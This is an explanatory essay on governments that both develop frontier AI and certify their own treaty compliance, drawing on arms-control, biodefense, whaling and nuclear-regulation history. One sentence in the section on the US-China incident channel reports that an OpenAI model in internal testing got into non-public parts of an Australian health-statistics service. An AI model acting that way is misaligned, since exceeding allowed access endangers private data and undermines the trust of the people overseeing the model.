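# When a Government Both Builds Frontier AI and Certifies Its Own Treaty Compliance

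## The conflict of interest in certifying one's own AI program

A government that develops artificial intelligence and also signs an agreement limiting that development has to report on its own compliance. This conflict of interest would be greatest in a national AI project, in which a government directs or owns the development of its country's most advanced AI. Such a project would probably aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. As of December 2026, no national project is publicly known to be developing frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), and no known binding agreement limits it. But both have advocates, and governments have had the same conflict of interest before, with reactors, weapons plants and biological laboratories.

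In a hypothetical case, two rival states agree to limit each training run, the computation in which a model learns from data, to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Some months later, an engineer in one state's national project adds up the logs and finds that its newest model took 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, 20% over the cap. The team exceeded the cap unintentionally, because hardware faults forced it to repeat parts of the run and it counted only the work that went into the final model. It also treated a later stage, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, as a separate run. Without the repeated work and the later stage, the total is 0.9 × 10²⁷.

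The engineer then reports this to the project's director, whose budget depends on the new model. The director tells a minister, who has promised the head of government a lead over the rival. An office in the foreign ministry has to file the yearly declaration, but it has no engineers and takes its figures from the project. All of these people owe their posts to the leader who started the project to win. If each of them prefers the reading under which repeated work does not count, the declaration goes out with the lower figure without anyone having lied.

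### Three roles in one government

As a developer, the government wants a capable model soon. As a regulator, it must decide whether a training run is safe and lawful, and stop it if it isn't. As a party to the treaty, it owes another state an accurate account of what it has done.

The most familiar conflict is between developer and regulator. A safety review delays the project, and where both sides report to the same leader, that leader can settle their dispute in the project's favour without outsiders ever learning of it. Ordinary sanctions are also much less effective, since a fine on a government project moves money from one public account to another. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress voted in 1974 to split the agency.

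The developer's interests also conflict with the state's duties under the treaty. A state benefits most from a cap when it exceeds the cap and its rival does not, so the project gains from a breach as long as the breach stays hidden. The project holds the evidence, including the logs, the chip inventory and the staff who witnessed the work. The more secret the work, the fewer officials can contradict the project's account of it.

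A less obvious conflict, between the government's roles as regulator and treaty party, would exist even if private companies built all the AI. A regulator's job is to find violations, but each one it finds embarrasses the government's diplomats, and a serious one may give the rival grounds to suspend its own obligations. The diplomats therefore have reason to prefer a regulator who interprets the treaty loosely or keeps violations quiet within the government, and a conscientious official can look disloyal for doing what the law requires.

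Public ownership matters because it puts all of these pressures under one chain of command. When a company trains the model, the regulator can investigate the company without investigating the regulator's own superiors. This separation is never complete, since governments favour national champions, but it gives someone in the state a reason to investigate.

However, a government that runs a project can know far more about it than a regulator usually knows about a private firm, and a leader who wants to keep the agreement can order a stop. Some writers also argue that a single national project would be an easier treaty partner than several competing companies. All of this depends on a leader who wants to comply and wants to know what the project is doing. In the invented case, the arrangement offers very little protection against a leader who would rather not hear about the restarts.

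### Who does the checking, and who has to believe it

Discussions of AI agreements sometimes confuse several ways a state can answer for its conduct. In self-certification, the state reviews its own conduct and declares that it is keeping the agreement. Domestic regulation adds a body with legal powers over the developer. For a government program, the more demanding form is external regulation, in which an agency outside the department that runs the program can issue binding orders to it. In verification, other parties to the agreement check compliance themselves, through inspectors, satellites, sensors or an international agency acting for them.

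Under self-certification, the lower figure declared for the oversized run would be final. An external regulator with its own engineers could demand the logs, decide that restarts count, and order the project to correct the declaration. Whether it would do so depends on its functional independence, meaning how separate its command, budget and staff are from those of the people it checks. Foreign inspectors might read the chips' meters directly, but only at sites the state has declared. They would miss an undeclared second data centre unless they had some other way to find it.

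A strong regulator therefore improves a state's self-certification but does not turn it into verification, because the rival still hears the result from the government concerned. A compliance body is any domestic organisation that checks whether a government program keeps its legal or treaty obligations. It may have to persuade two different audiences.

One audience for the certification is the state's own public, which mostly wants to know that the model is safe and will not help someone build a weapon, break into a hospital's network or escape its developers' control. A safety inspectorate with security-cleared staff might satisfy the public, even if it worked in secret and reported to a closed legislative committee, as long as people trusted the committee and knew that the inspectors could halt a training run.

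A foreign rival wants to know how large the training runs were, where the chips are and whether there is a hidden site. The security-cleared inspectors are of little use to the rival, because it sees them as employees of the state it suspects and their evidence is secret. Meters and foreign visits would suit the rival much better, but they could leave the public no safer, since a model trained with far less compute than the cap allows can still be dangerous.

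The two interests overlap. A rival has reason to fear an AI system that escapes human control in another country, and citizens may want their government to keep its word. But the interests can also conflict, because a frank public report on a dangerous capability reassures voters that someone is watching and also reveals to the rival what the new model can do.

### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

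In the United States, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable models. The closest thing to a government program is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. He directed the department to work with private firms to combine federal supercomputers and scientific datasets into one platform for training AI models and using them in research. The order is meant to advance scientific discovery and doesn't tell the department to build a rival to the companies' general-purpose systems. But it does make the department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, an AI developer.

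China's strongest models also come from companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, but the state is closer to them than the US government is to American firms. Rules in force since August 2023 require many providers of public generative-AI services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. State-backed funds also invest in chipmakers and some AI developers, so in parts of the industry the Chinese state already regulates businesses in which it has a financial interest.

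Whether the US government should own AI companies became a subject of debate in 2026. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for a full takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that the public cannot leave in the hands of oligarchs. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, and one pointed him to the large sums that France paid to industry for its nationalisations in the 1980s. Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

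Ackerman complains, in part, that the companies want to write their own rules. He cites a draft bill that Anthropic has promoted. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. This objection to letting developers judge themselves would apply equally to a government that owns an AI program.

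In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market think tank, opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and a "soft" kind that works through equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to pursue, choices now left to competition. He prefers broad-based taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

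Policymakers in Washington were discussing the soft kind. Thierer points to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a 50 percent public stake in the large AI companies, and to reports that senior Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits. The idea drew support from both parties, and Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), accused Republicans of hypocrisy for embracing it.

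Stakes of this kind would create the conflict of interest even without a national project. A government that owned half of a company would lose money whenever its safety agency delayed a release. It would also enter treaty talks with a financial reason to keep the cap high. The general regulation Thierer prefers would at least keep owner and regulator separate, though it would give a foreign rival nothing to inspect.

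### The US-China dialogue and the incident channel

China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement would matter most, have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents. Their regular trade negotiations first took up AI in September 2026, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a round in New York, according to *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster's 央视新闻. President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and at its close the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Researchers usually reserve the word superintelligence for systems far beyond human ability, but the Trump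 administration uses it for AI in general, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the term AI. Both texts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither government announced a limit on what it may build.

The channel has few known rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be grave enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what should follow an alert. The same article reports that in June 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing a model internally, the model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI said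 it had found no sign that individual patients' records were exposed to the model. It is unclear whether Washington should tell Beijing about such an incident. If the model had belonged to the US government, the officials deciding whether to report the incident would have been judging their own side's mistake.

Some people on the Chinese side have seen this gap. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), lists what the November round might settle: a shared definition of major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what should happen if a state fails to report. The last item is the difficult one because a state that conceals an incident in its own program will not report the concealment. A penalty for not reporting therefore means little unless the other side can discover the incident itself.

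On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgment in command. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the speech and notes that Trump, when he agreed to the alert system, had been reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more guarded the same day, telling reporters that the two sides had talked at a technical level but "we don't have anything to announce on it" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

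Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. At the wider summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). As of 17 November, the governments had announced no date for the round of AI talks promised for that month. A week later, Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri on what the two sides should discuss next, with a caption that still gave November as the date of the next session. These accounts don't establish whether the round took place, and none reports a result.

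The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged that AI always remain under human control, but mentions no such agreement. Neither government has said how the other could check what happens inside its chain of command. In the CNBC interview, Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, also argued that US laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

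## How governments judge their own treaty compliance today

The United States has a written procedure for deciding whether its military programs comply with the arms control treaties it has signed. The procedure starts with the organisation that wants to run a test and can go as far as the president. The State Department publishes a summary of the results each year. Every official who makes a decision in the procedure works for the executive branch, which also runs the programs.

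### Clearance inside the Pentagon

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2020) requires each military service or defence agency to seek clearance before any research, test, exercise or operation that could reasonably raise a question under a treaty. Officials who are unsure whether they need clearance must ask for it. Each service names a compliance manager for each treaty, but that manager works for the service, so the organisation planning a test makes the first judgement about whether anyone else should review it.

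The request goes to a compliance review group, which the department sets up "as necessary" for each treaty. A treaty manager appointed by the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment chairs the group. The other members represent the department's policy office, its general counsel and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The service that wants the test can send someone to argue for it. The general counsel's lawyers interpret the treaty, and the chair then writes a recommendation with reasons and any separate views from affected parts of the department. The under secretary uses this recommendation to decide whether to certify that the test is consistent with the treaty.

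That under secretary is the Pentagon's chief buyer of weapons, so the official who oversees the purchase of a new missile may also certify that its tests are lawful. The Navy has a similar overlap. The Department of the Navy's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2018) applies an earlier version of the directive and carries the office codes of the Navy's acquisition chief and of Strategic Systems Programs, which develops the Navy's submarine-launched missiles.

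The group's members have different interests. Military commanders often value a treaty for what it stops the other side from building, and the policy office has to answer when a treaty partner complains. But the members only advise, and the directive gives none of them a veto. The under secretary can stop a test by withholding the certificate. The secretary of defense and the president can also stop a test, and Congress can refuse to fund one it knows about.

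Compliance questions about the most secret work, in what the Pentagon calls special access programs, go first to the office that manages the program and to the chair of a separate senior review group, who then brings in the compliance review group. The directive does not provide for publishing any decision. Unlike some domestic watchdogs, the procedure was not designed to satisfy foreigners, and a treaty partner sees the reasoning behind a certificate only if Washington chooses to share it.

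### The yearly report

When a compliance problem emerges or a foreign government formally complains, several agencies review the matter together. The State Department gives legal and policy advice, and the intelligence agencies supply facts. If the departments still disagree, their heads can take the dispute to the National Security Council, where the president settles it.

The public sees very little of this until the State Department issues its yearly compliance report. The law that requires the report, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, calls for a detailed assessment of how well the United States has kept its own agreements. The State Department writes the report with the agreement of the director of national intelligence, after consulting the secretaries of defense and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The departments that build and maintain nuclear weapons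 therefore have a say in the findings about those weapons.

The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) has 51 pages, about four of them on the United States. The department found that the country met all its obligations in 2024. Its account of American compliance with the ban on biological weapons is one paragraph long and names no project, though some findings may appear only in secret annexes. The department wrote that where other countries had formally raised a "legitimate compliance concern", the United States had reviewed the matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance". Officials who start a review to confirm compliance are unlikely to find a breach, though the wording may be only diplomatic habit.

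The pages on chemical weapons are more convincing, because an international organisation verified that the United States had destroyed its declared stockpile. The pages on New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, are unusually frank. They list what the United States had stopped doing since 2023, including sending Russia data on its forces and admitting Russian inspectors, and describe these steps as lawful responses to Russian violations. That may well be legally correct, but the United States was judging the legality of its own decision to turn inspectors away.

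*U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) describes an earlier edition that gave the United States the same clean finding and raised concerns about several other countries. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows nuclear weapons, complained in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that this edition offered little evidence for its accusations. A country would publish a clean finding every year if it kept all its treaties or if it judged itself leniently, and a foreign reader cannot tell from the report which is true of the United States.

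### The 1985 reinterpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The hardest test of the procedure comes when the president wants a program that a treaty seems to forbid. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Each side could keep a small number of interceptors, launchers and radars at fixed sites on land. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

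Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty, dealt with future devices "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. Both governments accepted that neither could deploy such devices without a further agreement, but the wording was ambiguous about testing. On the narrow reading, Article V also applied to these devices, so neither side could test a laser weapon in orbit. On the broad reading, Article V covered only 1972 technology, so a state could develop and test anything newer as long as it did not deploy it.

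The difference began to matter after 1983, when President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program for a missile shield based partly in space. He promised to keep it within the treaty, and his administration at first accepted the narrow reading. McFarlane (1985) wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (McFarlane)* that the broad reading "came to light" while officials were searching the treaty and its negotiating record for the limits on SDI. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1986) traced it to a young lawyer consulting for the Defense Department. The broad reading could still be right, but the officials who went looking for it had an interest in protecting SDI.

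McFarlane announced the broad reading on television on 6 October 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* later recounted the immediate reaction. The Soviets said that SDI would violate the treaty, many European allies objected, and Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, complained that the new reading would gut it.

Reagan answered within the week, in the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985). He wrote that the narrow reading had been an American assertion that Soviet negotiators resisted, and that it reflected what the United States had hoped to get from the treaty more than what the two sides had agreed. This argument is serious because a treaty binds its parties to what they both accepted, and on Reagan's account the United States was observing a ban that the Soviet Union had never taken on. He called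 the broad reading "fully justified" but decided, as a matter of policy, to keep SDI within the narrow limits for the time being.

Paul Nitze, the administration's senior adviser on arms control, thought the law ambiguous and the timing poor. His memo to McFarlane the day after the broadcast, *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, pointed to a large radar that the Soviets were building near Krasnoyarsk, which Washington called a violation. The American case against the radar read the treaty as a whole, in light of its purpose, while the Soviet defence relied on one sentence in isolation. The broad reading of Statement D used the Soviet method, so adopting it could weaken the charge. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* noted that a *Pravda* article had cited an American source, a 1983 report to Congress by the US arms control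 agency, in support of the narrow reading.

By February 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to use the broad reading. He told Reagan that SDI had made astonishing progress, but that it could not try to hit a missile from space under the narrow limits and might lose its funding if it had to run ineffective tests. Officials had by then begun to call the broad reading the "legally correct interpretation", or LCI, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987), which are not a verbatim record. Sofaer was himself arguing for the broad reading, but his *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State (Sofaer)* described the legal work as "substantially advanced, but still incomplete" and proposed about six more months of study and talks with the Senate.

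Nobody at the meeting argued for the narrow reading. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, mentioned new evidence about what American officials had told the Soviets before 1985, and Weinberger dismissed it as "loose conversation". Attorney General Edwin Meese wanted the six months cut to three, saying the aim was to sell the new interpretation, not to find out whether they could. Secretary of State George Shultz agreed with Weinberger about the law but wanted to win over Congress first. Reagan asked why they couldn't go ahead without an announcement, and his national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, replied that Congress could cut SDI's funding if it was surprised. In the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 261* (1987), issued later that month, Reagan ordered consultations with Congress and key allies.

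According to a briefing paper for the same meeting, Reagan had ordered the defense secretary in 1985 to report every quarter on what the narrow limits were costing the program. Reagan had never received a report, but the same secretary was now telling him that the costs had become very high.

Nitze, the president's arms control adviser, tried to check the technical case and failed. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, he asked the SDI office which tests it would run under the broad reading and why that reading would allow them, but its officials refused to discuss the details. The physicist Sidney Drell told him that for roughly the next decade, neither reading would delay the necessary research, and that the proposed interceptor tests were meant to impress people in the Pentagon and Congress. Without the details from the SDI office, Nitze could not determine whether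 Drell was right.

The Senate put up the resistance that mattered. After months of pressure, Sam Nunn and three other senators obtained the treaty's negotiating records from the administration. Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, compared the broad reading with the negotiators' understanding of the treaty, what the Nixon administration had told senators before they approved it, and both countries' later conduct. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Treaty Mischief Earns Reaganites Another Rap*, he rejected the State Department's case on every count and predicted a constitutional crisis if Reagan acted without consulting Congress.

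The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reported that Sofaer's completed study again supported the broad reading, that Nunn's committee had already approved a bill to let Congress block tests outside the narrow reading, and that Reagan threatened a veto. SDI stayed within the narrow limits, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading. The executive branch had approved a reading that suited its own program, but senators who controlled the budget and could read the record kept it from acting on that reading.

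### Three secret biodefense projects

Nunn could fight the reinterpretation because McFarlane had announced it on television. But outsiders knew nothing of the legal judgements on three biodefense projects until September 2001, when the New York Times published *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001). The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop or acquire germs in types or amounts that have no protective or peaceful use, or weapons designed to spread them. It allows work on vaccines and other defences, but it does not define defensive research or provide for inspectors.

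In the first project, Clear Vision, the CIA wanted to know how well a small Soviet germ bomb would spread its contents. Its spies could not obtain one, so the agency built a replica, without a fuse and some other parts, and ran two sets of tests on it with harmless substitutes for germs. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercial equipment to find out how easily terrorists could do the same. The factory, which also produced only harmless substitutes, was code-named Bacchus, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Under Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had modified, to test the vaccine that American soldiers were receiving. Washington had asked Russia for a sample but had not received one.

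The CIA's own lawyers approved Clear Vision on the ground that its purpose was defensive. The White House learned of the project only after it had begun. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which reached the same conclusion. When the tests ended in 2000, officials reopened the question but could not agree. A State Department official argued that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model of a bomb, whatever the reason for building it. The CIA ended the project but kept its legal position.

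Pentagon lawyers cleared Jefferson. According to former officials, however, the Pentagon did not tell the White House about the factory, and nobody briefed President Clinton on any of the projects. The version of the Pentagon's directive that took effect in January 2001, *DODD 2060.1* (2001), already provided for a review group for each treaty. But a Pentagon group had no authority over a CIA project, and no official was responsible for considering all three projects together. Some Clinton officials told Miller and colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had worked on a germ bomb, a germ factory and stronger anthrax at the same time.

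Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, defended the work on the day the article appeared. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), she said that nobody in the government had yet made the modified anthrax, and that the convention lets a state study small quantities of a germ to protect people from it. She also said that lawyers, other agencies and members of Congress had heard about the project, and that secrecy kept useful information from enemies. When a reporter asked how the public could be sure the research was not producing an offensive capability, she pointed to the same reviews and repeated that the United States was compliant.

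Her legal argument has support from James Leonard, who led the delegation that negotiated the convention. He thought the research, as reporters described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal". He wanted it done openly, because a government that discloses such work gives others some evidence of its intentions.

In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement that would have required states to declare research of this kind and admit international inspectors. Officials told the Times that a significant reason was the need to keep such projects secret. Clarke denied the connection, but in the same answer she objected that the draft would have revealed information about American biodefense. If the officials were right, the government rejected international inspections partly to protect work whose legality it had judged for itself.

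The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002, planned a biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Kahn (2007) reported that the laboratory would do some classified research, which the United States had officially not done since it gave up biological weapons in 1969. The department set up a review group of its own officials to check whether the research complied with the Biological Weapons Convention. Someone was now responsible for checking, but critics objected that the department was still judging its own work and said reviewers should come from outside it.

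Another objection is that even an honest and competent reviewer could miss some of the harm. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, a study of research that creates a threat in order to assess it, concludes that such projects make biological attacks more likely because they weaken the international norm against causing disease on purpose. If so, much of the harm comes from what other governments conclude about the research, and a lawyer who compares the research with the text of the convention would not find that harm.

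### Judging one's own cause

Lawyers express the general objection in a Latin maxim, *nemo iudex in causa sua*, meaning that no one should be a judge in their own cause. The English judge Edward Coke applied it in 1610, after London's College of Physicians fined and jailed a doctor, Thomas Bonham, for practising without its licence. The college was entitled to half of such fines, and Coke held that it could not be both judge and party. Courts still use the rule to disqualify judges who have a stake in a case.

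The rule is much harder to apply between states, because no international court can hear a dispute unless the governments involved have accepted its authority. Without that acceptance, each government interprets its treaties for itself and may declare that it complies, though others don't have to believe it.

Members of the whaling convention had set commercial catches at zero, but Article VIII lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan issued such permits to its own Antarctic research programme, JARPA II. In 2010 Australia sued Japan over the whaling at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, whose authority both countries had accepted. Japan argued that the programme was scientific.

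In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice accepted that a government has some discretion over whaling permits, but held that the purpose of the killing "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". A commentary from Lancaster University (2014) identifies this passage as the basis for the court's power to review Japan's programme. The court asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether its design and conduct were reasonable given Japan's stated objectives. This test was objective, so the intentions of individual officials were irrelevant.

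The court examined whether the details of Japan's programme were consistent with each other. It did not try to define science or settle whaling policy, and it did not find that killing whales for research is always unreasonable. Japan had no studies showing that it had considered non-lethal methods. Its planned samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to give useful statistics on at least one central question, and it gave little justification for the number of minke whales it planned to take. Actual catches fell well short of the targets, the programme had no end date, and it had produced very little science. The judges concluded that JARPA II could broadly count as research but that its permits were not "for purposes of" research, and they ordered Japan to revoke them.

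The court found that Japan had followed the required procedure by sending its research plan, with the required information, to the whaling commission's scientific committee in advance, but that the programme still broke the treaty. Clarke's list of legal reviews and briefings likewise shows that officials had examined the work, but not that their answer was right. Under the court's test, the CIA's defensive purpose would not have been enough to show that Clear Vision complied either. A judge would have asked what the agency needed to learn and whether building and testing a bomb was a reasonable way to learn it, and the project might have passed.

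But such a judge would have needed the evidence. Japan had published its plan and targets, but nobody outside the US government knew that Clear Vision existed. The judge would also have needed authority over the case. On 7 October 1985, the day after McFarlane's broadcast, the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. China does not accept it either, and Japan changed its acceptance in 2015 to exclude disputes over marine life. An AI treaty between Washington and Beijing would therefore need its own clause sending disputes to a court or arbitrator, and both governments would have to leave that clause in place even after losing a case.

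## The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs and the split of 1974

The Pentagon and the State Department judge American treaty compliance under the same president who runs the weapons programs. Congress once separated judging from building in civilian nuclear power. Until January 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made the country's nuclear bombs, promoted nuclear power and licensed the plants that private companies built. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and almost everything else to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977.

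*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) gives the first detailed account of how the Act passed and what became of the two agencies. Wellock is the historian of the NRC and Boyle of the DOE, the AEC's two successors, but they wrote the book in their own names. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) covers the AEC's regulation of power plants from 1963 to 1971. Walker also worked for the NRC and had full access to the AEC's records, and he often judges the AEC harshly.

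### The laws of 1946 and 1954

Congress created the AEC in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and gave it ownership of all the material that could fuel a bomb and of the plants that produced it. The AEC's main tasks were to make this material and to develop and test weapons. Civilian uses were a much lower priority. Five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, decided policy by majority vote.

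The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors if the AEC licensed them. The AEC had to encourage this new industry and protect the public from it. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby warned that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", and Walker found that many AEC officials shared this fear.

A sensible argument for keeping both jobs in one agency was that two agencies would have had to compete for the very few people who understood reactors. The AEC and its overseers in Congress also expected separate agencies to quarrel.

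The AEC's overseers sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each house of Congress. It was the only committee that supervised the AEC, and Congress usually passed what it recommended. The committee shared the AEC's interest in promoting nuclear power and often criticised the agency for moving too slowly.

### Separate staff under the same commissioners

The AEC tried to answer complaints about its conflict of interest without giving up either job. In 1961 the commissioners removed the regulatory staff from the control of the general manager, who ran the rest of the agency, and had the head of regulation, a lawyer named Harold Price, report directly to them. From 1962, licensing boards made up mostly of outside technical experts held the public hearings on new plants. The AEC also barred its regulatory staff from discussing a contested case privately with the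 commissioners. Since 1957, Congress had already required a committee of outside reactor experts to review every application and publish its advice. It imposed this requirement after the committee proved more cautious than the AEC's staff about an experimental reactor.

In 1963 the AEC's regulators moved to their own building, 18 miles from headquarters. The immediate reason was a shortage of office space, but the distance suited people in other divisions, who wanted the regulators isolated, few in number and overworked. The regulatory staff grew from 339 in 1964 to 540 in 1971, in an agency of about 7,000 people. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent a sixth of their time on regulation.

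The regulators' workload grew much faster than their staff. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, and many were to be four or five times as powerful as any plant then running. Manufacturers designed them by scaling up from the small plants, so the regulators had to judge designs that nobody had operated.

These reforms gave the regulators some functional independence, but the same five commissioners both set the pace of reactor development and made the final decisions on licences. Price told the Joint Committee, "I work for the Commission and I work under their policy guidance."

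The AEC's promotional role could also affect its rules. By the mid-1960s the AEC was celebrating nuclear power as commercially competitive, but it still licensed new plants as research facilities, on the ground that the technology had not yet proved its "practical value". The AEC could defend this classification because the large plants had no long operating record, but it also exempted utilities from a review under competition law. Congress ended the practice in December 1970.

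### The accident study that the AEC withheld

In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven, one of the AEC's own laboratories, estimated the damage from the worst reactor accident they could imagine in a report known as WASH-740. In the summer of 1964 Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee asked for an update. Congress would soon have to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which provided up to $560 million in compensation after a nuclear accident, most of it from the government.

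For the update, the Brookhaven team assumed that the core of a large modern reactor melted, every safety system failed and a hole opened in the containment building. They estimated that such an accident could cause $17 billion in damage and contaminate between 10,000 and 100,000 square kilometres, the larger area approaching the size of Pennsylvania.

Any estimate would cause problems for the AEC. A frightening one would help opponents of nuclear power, including the coal industry, while a reassuring one would make it hard to explain why reactor owners needed government insurance. An official in the division that developed reactors proposed changing the study's assumptions so that it covered less extreme accidents, but the proposal was not adopted.

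Clifford Beck, who led the update for the AEC, hoped that a very low probability would make the damage figures less alarming. He hired a consulting firm, which examined about 1,500 reactor-years of experience (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). The firm could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. Simple statistics would give the same limit if no catastrophe had occurred in that time. If the chance per reactor-year is *p*, the chance of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^1500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.002, or 1 in 500. The true risk could have been far lower, but the record was too short to show it. Beck's draft also cited expert estimates as low as one in a billion, which the operating data could not support.

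Beck then showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, whose chairman urged the AEC to send Congress only a brief statement. Commissioner John Palfrey objected. He told his colleagues that the AEC was considering reactors in cities while asking Congress to insure companies against accidents at those reactors. He argued that it was hard to explain why a risk small enough for city residents to bear was too large for the manufacturers, and that hiding the Brookhaven work would make this look worse.

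Palfrey lost the argument and went along with the decision. In June 1965 Seaborg sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter, which Holifield had approved in draft. Seaborg wrote that a major accident was very unlikely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 report had estimated. He gave no figures and did not mention that Brookhaven had drafted a report. Another commissioner, James Ramey, persuaded a trade journal not to write about the study. When the activist David Pesonen asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that no new report existed or was planned. Congress extended the insurance for ten years. The AEC released the drafts only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

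Walker accepts that the letter summarised the main conclusions accurately and that the study contained no important scientific discovery, but he still concludes that the AEC's "commitment to nuclear development compromised the integrity of its regulatory program". The industry saw the evidence before the public did, but the decision did not require a corrupt regulator. Beck had wanted to publish at least the general results, and the Brookhaven scientists reported what they found. The commissioners had to weigh candour about safety against harm to an industry they were legally required to promote.

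### Calvert Cliffs and the emergency cooling hearings

By 1970 the AEC also had to deal with the environmental movement. The new National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC wrote rules that kept this duty narrow. Its licensing boards did not have to consider environmental questions other than radiation unless someone raised them, and could not consider them at all in hearings announced before March 1971. They also had to accept other agencies' findings on water quality.

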